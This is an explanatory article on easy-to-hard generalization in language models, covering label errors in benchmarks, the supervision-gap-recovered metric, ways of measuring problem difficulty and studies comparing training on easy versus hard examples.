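# Easy-to-hard generalization: training on reliably labeled simple problems

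## The labeling problem and the basic experiment

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems when its training labels came only from easy ones. A label is the answer or judgment that a training procedure treats as correct, such as the solution to an exam question or a verdict that a piece of code has a bug. People can reliably label thousands of school science questions, but on many of the questions where an advanced AI system would be most useful, correct answers are expensive, disputed or unknown. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot judge reliably. The easy-to-hard approach is to train only on problems whose answers people can trust, and to rely on the model to behave correctly on the rest.

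Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to challenge AI models, includes a physics question whose official answer was wrong. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of four distant stars. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ and θ₃₄ are the angles the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4 and between stars 3 and 4. The official answer was −√2, which is impossible because one minus a cosine is never negative. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit the question for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, and the reviewer found that the question's author had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic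 error in the last line.

Slips like this are common at that level. The audit covered 98 physics questions from the exam on which the grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to a defective question or answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The audit covered only suspicious cases, so 86 in 98 is not the exam's error rate, but the 86 defective items alone make up 43% of its 202 text-only physics questions. Across four physics benchmarks, pairs of reviewers examined 196 questions and disagreed about what had gone wrong on 56. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam and found that 668 questions passed as written, 1,143 passed after repairs, and 689 remained unresolved.

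Training a model on the four-stars answer key would push it away from the right answer. Checking every label more carefully helps up to a point, and the 689 unresolved questions suggest where that point is.

### How models learn

Most of the experiments use large language models. A developer first pretrains the model, adjusting billions of numerical parameters so that it predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model learns facts and a good deal of problem-solving skill from these documents, even though nobody labels them by hand. The developer then fine-tunes the model by adjusting its parameters further on a much smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, this dataset pairs each problem *x* with a desired answer *y*, and training minimizes the average of −log *p*(*y*|*x*), which is large when the model gives *y* a low probability.

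Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score can come from a plain rule, such as whether the final answer matches a key. It can also come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on judgments of outputs so that it can score new ones. The difference matters here, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, point out: matching against a key is useless on a hard problem with no key, whereas a reward model trained on easy problems will still return a score. (Whether the score is any good is another matter.)

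Some methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. A linear probe takes as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) fed a model each question joined to each candidate answer, took the activations *z* at the end of the text, and computed a weighted sum *w*ᵀ*z* as the candidate's score. The prediction is the candidate with the highest score, and training fits only the weights *w*.

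### The standard experiment

The experimenter starts with problems whose correct answers are all known, sorts them by difficulty, and hides the labels of the hard ones. The model trains on easy problems with their labels, then attempts hard problems. The experimenter uses the hidden labels only to score its answers. One dataset that Hase and colleagues used has 1,746 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, with 1,143 high-school questions classed as easy and 603 college questions classed as hard.

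Suppose the model trained on high-school questions gets 55% of the college questions right. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the design includes two comparison runs. In the unsupervised run, the same pretrained model answers the hard questions with no training labels for the task. In the hard-trained run, the model is trained on correct labels for hard problems, which the proposal assumes nobody has. This run estimates how well the model would do with perfect supervision.

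A fair comparison requires the easy-trained and hard-trained runs to have the same number of training examples, and all runs to be tested on hard questions that none of them trained on. This uses up hard data quickly. Hase and colleagues had only 603 college questions to divide between training and testing, so they limited fine-tuning and probing to 160 examples. They repeated each run with five random draws of the training set.

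The experiment also needs trustworthy labels for the hard problems, so it works only on problems that somebody has managed to answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. "Hard" in these experiments therefore means harder than the training problems. Bad labels on the hard problems also distort the scores. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and 79% on the questions that remained after Ansari and colleagues audited it and removed the defective ones.

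### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues condense the three runs into one number, the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores on hard test problems. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the data each model trained on. An SGR of 0% means that easy labels didn't improve the score, and 100% means that they improved it as much as hard labels did.

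If the unsupervised model scores 50%, the easy-trained model 58% and the hard-trained model 60%, then easy labels gain 8 of the 10 points that hard labels gain, so SGR is 80%.

Now suppose the unsupervised model scores 58%, the easy-trained model 59% and the hard-trained model 60% (also invented). SGR is then 50%. If the easy-trained model's true score is 60%, SGR is 100%, and if it is 58%, SGR is zero. A one-point error changes SGR this much because the hard-trained model leads the unsupervised model by only 2 points. In general, an error of *e* points in the easy-trained score shifts SGR by *e* divided by that gap, and errors in the other two scores also affect it. One-point errors are common. On 603 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about 2 points from the choice of questions alone, although comparing runs on the same questions cancels some of that.

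The problem shows up in real data. For the high-school-to-college comparison, Hase and colleagues estimate an SGR of 0.97 with a 95% margin of ±0.59. On StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining several facts, the estimate is 0.72 ± 0.93, which is consistent with easy labels having no effect and with their outperforming hard ones. Hase and colleagues describe their six main SGR results as statistically significant, but the p-value for each of these two is 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold. On grade-school science questions, with 1,588 hard test items, the margin for one measure of difficulty shrinks to ±0.10. The study's headline range of 70% to 100% is subject to these margins.

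SGR can also mislead because it doesn't measure how good the model is. For example, invented scores of 20%, 24% and 24% give an SGR of 100%, even though the model fails about three questions in four. SGR also assumes that the hard-trained model's score is a ceiling. Sun and colleagues chose not to report it because models trained only on easier problems sometimes beat models trained on every level of difficulty, particularly with reinforcement learning. I would not trust an SGR reported without the three scores used to calculate it.

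### Three responses to missing labels

Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels on easy problems and no labels on hard ones. Sun and colleagues provide worked solutions for the easy problems and only the questions for the hard ones. Label errors are a minor concern. The risk is that the model is used on harder problems than it was trained on, and nothing in the training set shows what changes as problems get harder. Training never penalizes a habit that works on every easy problem, such as applying the one formula that fits, but the same habit can fail on hard problems.

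Weak-to-strong generalization uses unreliable labels on the hard problems themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new problems, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for human supervisors and the large one for an AI system more capable than its supervisors. The training problems resemble the ones that matter, but the labels contain systematic errors that a capable student can learn to reproduce. The usual score, performance gap recovered (PGR), uses the weak teacher's performance as its baseline, whereas SGR uses the unsupervised model's.

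A different approach is to help people label the hard problems. An AI system might criticize another system's answer, or break a problem into pieces small enough for a person to check. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasons that evaluating an answer should be easier than producing one, and that assistance should make evaluation easier still. Leike's team at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in code, then gave its critiques to people judging whether solutions were correct. People did better on average with the critiques, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. Researchers often score such experiments by "sandwiching", which means paying stronger experts for better labels and comparing the assisted people's judgments with them. This stops working once there are no stronger experts. Leike uses the term scalable oversight only for this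 kind of assistance, while Hase and colleagues use it for the labeling problem as a whole.

### Eliciting and teaching

The usual explanation for why easy labels help with hard problems is that the model can already solve many of the hard ones, and training only has to bring this out. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor needs only to elicit that knowledge, which means getting the model to use what it already knows rather than teaching it something new.

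For example, solving the four-stars question requires knowing how relativity changes the angles between light rays for a moving observer. If the model learned that in pretraining, a few solved high-school problems might be enough to make it answer carefully and correctly. If it didn't, it can't learn it from high-school problems, because they contain no relativity.

It is tempting to assume that fine-tuning elicits and reinforcement learning teaches, or the other way around. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that neither method is tied to either effect. Their test is whether training makes more probable what the model could already produce within a practical budget of attempts, or extends what it can produce. Their mathematics shows why the starting point matters so much. When reinforcement learning includes a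 penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best achievable probabilities *q* of two answers *a* and *b* satisfy

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability and *R* the reward. Say the correct answer starts at 1% and a popular wrong one at 50% (invented figures). The correct answer overtakes once its reward advantage exceeds β times log 50, or about 3.9β. That can look like a new ability appearing suddenly, though the model was already producing the answer once in a hundred tries. An answer that starts at one in a trillion will, in practice, never turn up to be rewarded. Supervised fine-tuning, meanwhile, can teach if its examples contain solutions the model would not have found, which easy examples of a hard skill by definition do not.

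Accuracy doesn't show whether training elicited a dormant ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a dormant ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise in both cases. They propose estimating how much generalizable information the model absorbs during training. Their estimate is the model's total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it, minus the finished model's total loss on the same number of fresh examples. Eliciting a dormant ability should take less of this information than teaching a new one.

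Experimental evidence suggests that in many cases training elicits abilities the model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters seem too few to encode a new skill, but they could plausibly trigger an existing one. Hase and colleagues also interpret their results as elicitation and do not conclude that easy examples taught entirely new skills. If this interpretation is right, a high SGR partly reflects what the model learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues caution that pretraining text contains many examples of people performing these tasks well, so elicitation may be easier in current experiments than it would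 be for abilities no human has shown.

### Origins

Sorting training problems by difficulty is older than language models. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones to improve performance on the hard ones. In 2021, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly, on easy problems only and ran them for more steps on harder ones. *DART* (2026) continues this line of work. Some of the earlier work on large language models relied on prompts. Yao Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 models did better on reasoning problems when the solved examples in the prompt took more steps, which was evidence against using easy examples. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy problems in an appendix to their 2023 weak-to-strong study, and the studies by Hase and colleagues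 and by Sun and colleagues appeared in 2024. Later results have been less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, rather than by human judgments of difficulty, and found that generalization was often limited and weakened as the gap between training and test difficulty grew.

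## Deciding which problems are easy and which are hard

An easy-to-hard experiment starts by sorting problems into easy and hard, and "hard" can mean several things. People may be unable to solve a problem, or unable to label it, meaning they can't reliably tell which answer is correct. A model may get the problem wrong. The problem may just be long. There may be no agreed criteria for a good answer, as with a policy proposal.

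A problem can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. Finding the prime factors of a very large number takes enormous computation, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them is quick, so the problem is hard to solve and easy to label. Simple questions can also have unreliable labels. The high-school and college science questions in the previous section come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of these exam questions, and estimated that 6.49% of the full collection has errors. They found errors in 57% of the sampled virology questions. Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys were fairly simple, and Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were extracted from a textbook.

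For supervision, the most important sense of "hard" is "hard to label", because the proposal depends on the training labels being right. Hase and colleagues define hardness this way. A problem might be hard to label because it requires specialist training, because equally qualified people disagree about it, or because finding the answer requires an expensive experiment. Difficulty for the model also matters, because if the model already solves the "hard" problems, training on easy labels has nothing left to improve. A good test set is therefore both hard to label and hard for the model. Problems with no agreed criteria mainly make results difficult to check, which a later section covers.

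### The measures

Nobody can read labeling difficulty directly off a problem, so experimenters use stand-ins.

| Measure | What it records | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The education level at which people can usually answer | No |
| Expert rating | A specialist's score, such as 1 to 3 | No |
| Bloom's skill level | The kind of thinking required, from remembering (1) to evaluating (5) | No |
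| Question length | Number of words | No |
| Model's opinion | Which of two questions a model picks as easier | No |
| Answer length | Number of characters | Yes |
| Reasoning steps | Steps in a human-written solution | Yes |
| Minimum description length | Small models' average probability for the correct answer | Yes |
| People's results | Who solved the problem and who failed | Yes |
| Model success rate | Share of a model's attempts that are correct | Yes |

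Any of these measures works in an experiment, but in real use the ones in the bottom half of the table can't be used for hard problems because the answers are missing. None of the measures directly records how often a qualified labeler gets a problem wrong.

Minimum description length comes from data compression: a label is cheap to transmit if a model can predict it after little training. Hase and colleagues took four models of roughly 7 billion parameters and trained each on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples. For a new question *x* with correct answer *y*, they averaged the probability that the resulting models gave to *y*:

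$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{4 \cdot 5}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} p_{m,n}(y \mid x)$$

Hase and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the probability that small models gave its labeled answer as they were trained on more examples. A question is easy if the probability climbs quickly to 0.9, and hard if it stays near chance, which is 0.25 for a four-option question. Where a dataset was too small to spare the training examples, they used the same models with no training. Problems the small models miss stand in for problems people can't label. The method fails when the small models can't do the task at all, so Hase and colleagues dropped it for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It should also rate questions with wrong answer keys as hard, because a small model that can answer correctly will give the wrong key a low probability.

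Some problem sets come with difficulty ratings. Each problem in MATH, a widely used set of contest problems, has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Chess puzzles have finer ratings. The chess site Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and adjusts both ratings afterward. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *r* solves a puzzle rated *s* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*s* − *r*)/400)), so a 1600-rated player has about a 9% chance against a 2000-rated puzzle. Burns and colleagues classed puzzles rated 2000 or above as hard, and tried cutoffs between 800 and 1300 for easy ones. They caution that the rating covers a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while their models predicted only the first.

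Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates people's abilities and problems' difficulties together from a record of who solved what. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used this version:

$$P(\text{person } u \text{ solves problem } i) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-(\theta_u-b_i)}}$$

where θ is the person's ability, *b* the problem's difficulty and *c* the chance of guessing correctly. On a four-option question, a person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, and someone two units weaker succeeds 34% of the time. The advantage over a plain percentage is that it takes account of who tried. A problem that 30% of olympiad contestants solve should score as harder than one that 30% of ordinary pupils solve.

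Easy2Hard-Bench has six datasets, with a difficulty score from 0 to 1 for every problem. Three base their scores on human results: math contests, programming contests and chess puzzles. For programming and chess, Ding and colleagues used Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is and how players' skill changes. The other three are GSM8K, the ARC grade-school science questions and Winogrande, a commonsense test. Their scores come from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. In the math contests, a question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.13. A question about the largest number of distinct integers a 16-by-16 table can hold, when no row or column has more than four distinct integers, scores 0.78.

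A model's own success rate is the simplest measure to define. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, let a model attempt each question *K* times and took the share of correct answers:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\text{attempt } k \text{ is correct}]$$

They used 50 attempts for smaller models and 5 for the largest. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 attempts and 22 with 5, so five attempts give only a rough ordering. The measure also depends on what counts as success. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Burns and colleagues used several models instead of several attempts, and defined a problem's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided every larger model does too.

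### How far the measures agree

Hase and colleagues checked their measures by having Meta's language model Llama-2-70b answer questions at each difficulty level. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure except answer length on MMLU. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so problems that are hard by one measure are often not hard by another. A result may therefore depend on the measure used, and Hase and colleagues recommend testing with several.

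Question length looks like an especially weak measure of difficulty. On about 3,000 contest problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between length and difficulty for humans (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). Length can also mislead models that judge difficulty. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and converted its choices into Elo ratings. The ratings matched MATH's difficulty levels fairly well but did worse on some language tasks. There, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context could make them easier for small models.

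The disagreement between people and models is more serious. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used exams that students had taken, including 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with results from more than 300 medical students. It gave the same questions to 21 models, up to GPT-5, and used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was for them. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT math. Among the third of questions hardest for students, 70% on the medical exam and 32% on SAT math were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Among the questions easiest for students, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half the models.

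The correlation is low partly because nearly every model answers three quarters of the medical questions correctly, which leaves few to rank by difficulty. This is also a problem for easy-to-hard experiments, and newer models will have made it worse. The gap also appears outside exams. On *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between difficulty for human solvers and models' miss rates.

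Model-based difficulty scores match human judgments better in some areas than in others. Ding and colleagues showed people pairs of problems, asked which was harder, and took the majority of five votes. The scores matched people's choices on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, but on only 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many participants said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs. People may not agree much on which short factual questions are harder, which would leave little for a model-based score to match.

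### How models represent difficulty

A model might represent a problem's difficulty internally even if it judges difficulty badly when asked. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained linear probes to predict Easy2Hard-Bench difficulty scores from the activations of 60 models before they began to answer. The best probes reached rank correlations of 0.88 with the human-derived scores for math contests and 0.81 with those for programming contests, but 0.58 with the model-derived scores for GSM8K.

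Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning on 8,890 math problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. During training, probes for human-judged difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for model-judged difficulty got worse, by up to half in some layers. After removing the overall trend, they found that checkpoints with better human-difficulty probes had higher accuracy, and those with better model-difficulty probes had slightly lower accuracy.

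In this comparison, the human scores belong to contest problems and the model scores to grade-school word problems, so the type of problem could explain the difference. The GSM8K scores also record how other models did on a leaderboard, so a worsening probe might only mean that training removed information about those models' mistakes. The follow-up by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues fixes both flaws by using the same contest questions for both kinds of difficulty and by measuring each model's own success rate. The gap remained, with probes reaching 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own.

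For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the own-success correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort increased. Part of that drop could be noise, since this was the model given only five attempts per question. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including ones it reliably solved. Even so, the probes for its own success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did.

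These probes suggest a way to sort unlabeled problems by human difficulty without knowing their answers. But the probes are trained on problems people have attempted and scored. Applying them to problems beyond that range is another case of easy-to-hard generalization, and there would be no human scores to check the results against.

### Sorting a dataset step by step

The MMLU science set, with 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions, is small enough to show the whole procedure.

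1. **Choose the measure.** School level suits this set. It comes with the question's subject ("high school physics", "college physics"), needs no answer key, and plausibly tracks how much expertise a labeler needs. Sorting by small models' success would instead push questions with wrong keys into the hard group, and the experimenter would mistake bad labels for difficulty.

2. **Set the cutoffs before training anything.** School level splits this set in two, with no middle group. For length and description length, Hase and colleagues cut at the 30th and 70th percentiles and set the middle aside. Without that gap, measurement error decides where borderline problems go: one geometry problem in Easy2Hard-Bench scores 0.262 with an uncertainty of 0.073. The cutoff must also leave enough hard problems for both training and testing.

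3. **Confirm that accuracy falls.** Run the model on both groups with the same prompt. With groups this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a drop of less than about 5 points could be chance. Sorting these questions by answer length would fail this check. The two groups would be about equally difficult, easy-trained and hard-trained models would score about the same, and the experimenter would report excellent easy-to-hard generalization where there was no difficulty gap to cross. A strong model that already gets nearly all the college questions right creates a similar problem.

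4. **Check the labels at every level.** First count how often each answer option is correct in each group. StrategyQA, whose answers are all yes or no, shows what can go wrong: splitting it by answer length puts every "no" in one group and every "yes" in the other, so a model could learn to give the same answer every time. Then have experts recheck a sample from each group. Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 20% of the college chemistry questions they sampled. With 100 chemistry questions in the test portion of MMLU, that is about 20 defective questions, or 3% of the college group. Errors in the high-school group would do more harm, since those are the labels the model learns from.

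5. **Check that length or topic isn't standing in for difficulty.** EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, lists 100 computer science questions at each level in MMLU's test portion. That is about a sixth of the college group but only about a tenth of the high-school group. The computer science questions are also longer. EvalScope's *mmlu redux* page gives a mean prompt length of 632 characters for college computer science and 451 for college chemistry. A model trained on the high-school group might therefore struggle with the college group partly because it saw fewer programming questions. Drawing the same number of questions per subject from both levels removes that explanation. To look for remaining differences, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to guess the level from word counts or word frequencies alone. On the contest problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word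 frequencies predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, not far below the probes, so wording can give away much of the difficulty even where length doesn't.

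## Training a model to answer from easy examples

The most direct approach is to train a model on the easy problems and have it answer the hard ones. Hase and colleagues did this with four sets of questions and several openly available models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their main results, which later studies usually compare against, come from the base version of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70b, meaning the version pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

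### The reference experiment

| Question set | Easy | Hard | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, with examples | SGR on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 86% | 92% | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (five science and math subjects) | High school | College | 48% | 57% | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 62% | 73% | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
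| GSM8K (math word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 5% | 56% | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

The two columns show accuracy on questions of every difficulty, one with no solved examples in the prompt and the other with eight to ten examples of mixed difficulty. In the first three sets, labeled examples of any kind add only 6 to 10 points.

Hase and colleagues tested in-context learning, linear probing and fine-tuning. For in-context learning, they put 10 solved examples in the prompt, or 8 for StrategyQA and GSM8K. They used 160 examples for linear probing and for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned with QLoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters in compressed form and trains small matrices added to them. With so few examples, fine-tuning took only about 12 update steps. In the main experiments on StrategyQA and GSM8K, the examples included human-written reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning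 before answering.

With in-context learning, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gain from hard examples on every dataset. The ARC result is the most robust. When Hase and colleagues sorted ARC by expert rating or Bloom's skill level instead of grade, SGR was 98% and 100%, respectively. Model size made little difference. On the college questions, SGR was near 100% for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

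Fine-tuning gave the same range on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but did worse on GSM8K. Hase and colleagues respond that across GSM8K problems of all lengths, training on easy examples worked as well as training on hard ones, because easy examples prepared the model better for short and medium problems. This matters if the goal is a good average score, but it helps little if the long problems need to be solved.

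### Format and content

The model may have needed the ten solved examples only to see what an answer should look like. To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format as the real ones, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. They used these as prompt examples for the hard MMLU and StrategyQA questions, with Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7b.

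Accuracy on the hard questions depended on how difficult the examples were, which would not have happened if only the format mattered. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. In this test, which left out the written reasoning, Llama-2-70b gained nothing from hard examples on StrategyQA.

Format is therefore not the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. The check also left out GSM8K, where format probably matters most. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5% to 56% with eight worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic, so most of that rise presumably came from showing the model how to lay out a solution.

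### Distance between training and test

High-school questions are only one step below college questions. To widen the gap, Hase and colleagues kept the college questions as the test and took the examples from ARC's school science questions. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. SGR also fell somewhat with the other fitting methods.

It is surprising that 3rd-grade science helps with college questions at all. The decline is small in absolute terms. If examples raise accuracy on the college questions by about 8.5 points, as they do on the whole MMLU set, then 17 points of SGR is about 1.5 points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 questions. The drop from 97% with high-school examples to 74% is harder to interpret, because the source of the examples changed along with their difficulty.

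### Results that favor harder examples

Burns and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on chess puzzles. They fine-tuned models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family to predict the best next move from a game's earlier moves, training each on up to 50,000 puzzles rated 1300 or below. Fine-tuning improved performance on the full range of test puzzles, and often on those rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. If training on hard puzzles helps at all, the SGR for puzzles rated 2000 or higher is therefore about zero or negative.

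The models were already decent chess players before this training. Their pretraining data included many recorded games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Training on tens of thousands of simple puzzles may have made them play below that level, although Burns and colleagues did not test this.

Their results on language tasks were more mixed. In one experiment, they kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels, so that only difficulty varied. Raising the difficulty cutoff generally raised accuracy on a test set of all difficulties, although large models trained on easy examples often performed well. In another, they trained on the 30% or 50% of examples that GPT-4 had rated easiest, and generalization was very good. They call this result preliminary and warn that noisy ratings may have inflated it by putting hard examples in the easy group.

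Two older studies also favor harder examples. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded how a model's answers changed during training. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model about 200 times smaller than Llama-2-70b. For an example *x* with correct label *y*, they computed the average probability that the model gave the label over *E* passes through the data, and how much that probability varied:

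$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y \mid x), \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y \mid x)-\hat{\mu}\right)^2}$$

Easy examples are those where the model's probability for the correct answer, averaged over training, is high. Hard examples have a low average, and ambiguous ones have a probability that varies a lot during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues then retrained the model on different thirds of Winogrande, a commonsense test. Accuracy on held-out questions was 69.4% with the easiest third, 73.3% with a random third, 77.9% with the hardest third, 78.7% with the most ambiguous third and 79.7% with all the data.

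These figures come from a test set of mixed difficulty, so they don't show how the easy-trained model did on hard questions. Swayamdipta and colleagues also found two problems with hard examples. They built a classifier to flag suspicious examples and rechecked a sample by hand. In Winogrande, 67% of the flagged examples they checked had a wrong label or were ambiguous, against 13% of the others. When they trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, it did no better than chance, but replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones fixed the problem.

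Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, tested prompts of eight solved problems on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex models. On GSM8K, GPT-3's accuracy was 55.4% when the problems had about nine reasoning steps each, up from 48.1% with a standard hand-written prompt of about three steps per problem. Because the nine-step prompt also had more steps in total, the researchers compared 24 three-step problems with 8 nine-step ones, so that both prompts had 72 steps. On 200 questions, accuracy was 58.5% with the nine-step problems and 51% with the three-step ones. On StrategyQA, harder examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.0%, but Codex did slightly better with simple ones.

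Fu and colleagues contradict themselves about which questions the harder examples helped with, which is the result that matters for easy-to-hard generalization. In their text, they write that complex prompts matched simple ones on hard problems and did better on easier ones, which would pose no challenge to Hase and colleagues. In the caption of the accompanying chart, they write that on GSM8K, simple prompts were better for problems of up to three steps and complex prompts were better for complex problems. The caption fits Hase and colleagues' GSM8K results, in which hard examples were better for hard problems and easy examples were better for the rest.

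### The closest re-test

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-trained models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They split each of six question sets into ten equal groups by how hard the questions are for language models, trained on one group, and tested on the other nine. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, training on the easiest tenth helped on neighboring groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Across the six sets, when the training and test groups differed greatly in difficulty, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Training produced almost no gain anywhere on ARC, and on GSM8K it produced moderate gains for Qwen models but mostly none for Llama models.

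MMLU-Pro provides the strongest evidence because it has about 1,200 questions in each group, while ARC has 117, GSM8K has 132, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, has 76. At 80% accuracy on 117 questions, the standard error is nearly 4 points, and Kordi and colleagues used a single random seed. I would give little weight to any single comparison on the small sets, but the fading gains on MMLU-Pro are unlikely to be due to chance.

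### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in so many ways that a direct contradiction is hard to find.

| Study | Models | Labeled examples per run | Main comparison | Separate hard test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Llama-2 and similar | 8–10, or 160 | Untrained and hard-trained | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | GPT-4 family | 25,000–50,000 | Untrained, and trained on other difficulties | Yes |
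| Swayamdipta and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | About 13,000 | Random and harder thirds | No |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-3, Codex | 8 | Random, standard and simpler prompts | Only a breakdown by steps |
| Kordi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 | About 76–1,200 | Untrained | Yes |

If easy examples work by eliciting abilities a model already has, they should help little when the model has to learn the task from them. This is consistent with results on Winogrande, which RoBERTa-large learned from thousands of examples, while Llama-2-70b needed only ten. Hase and colleagues suggest that training may encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of what is true, an idea that later work on probes examines directly.

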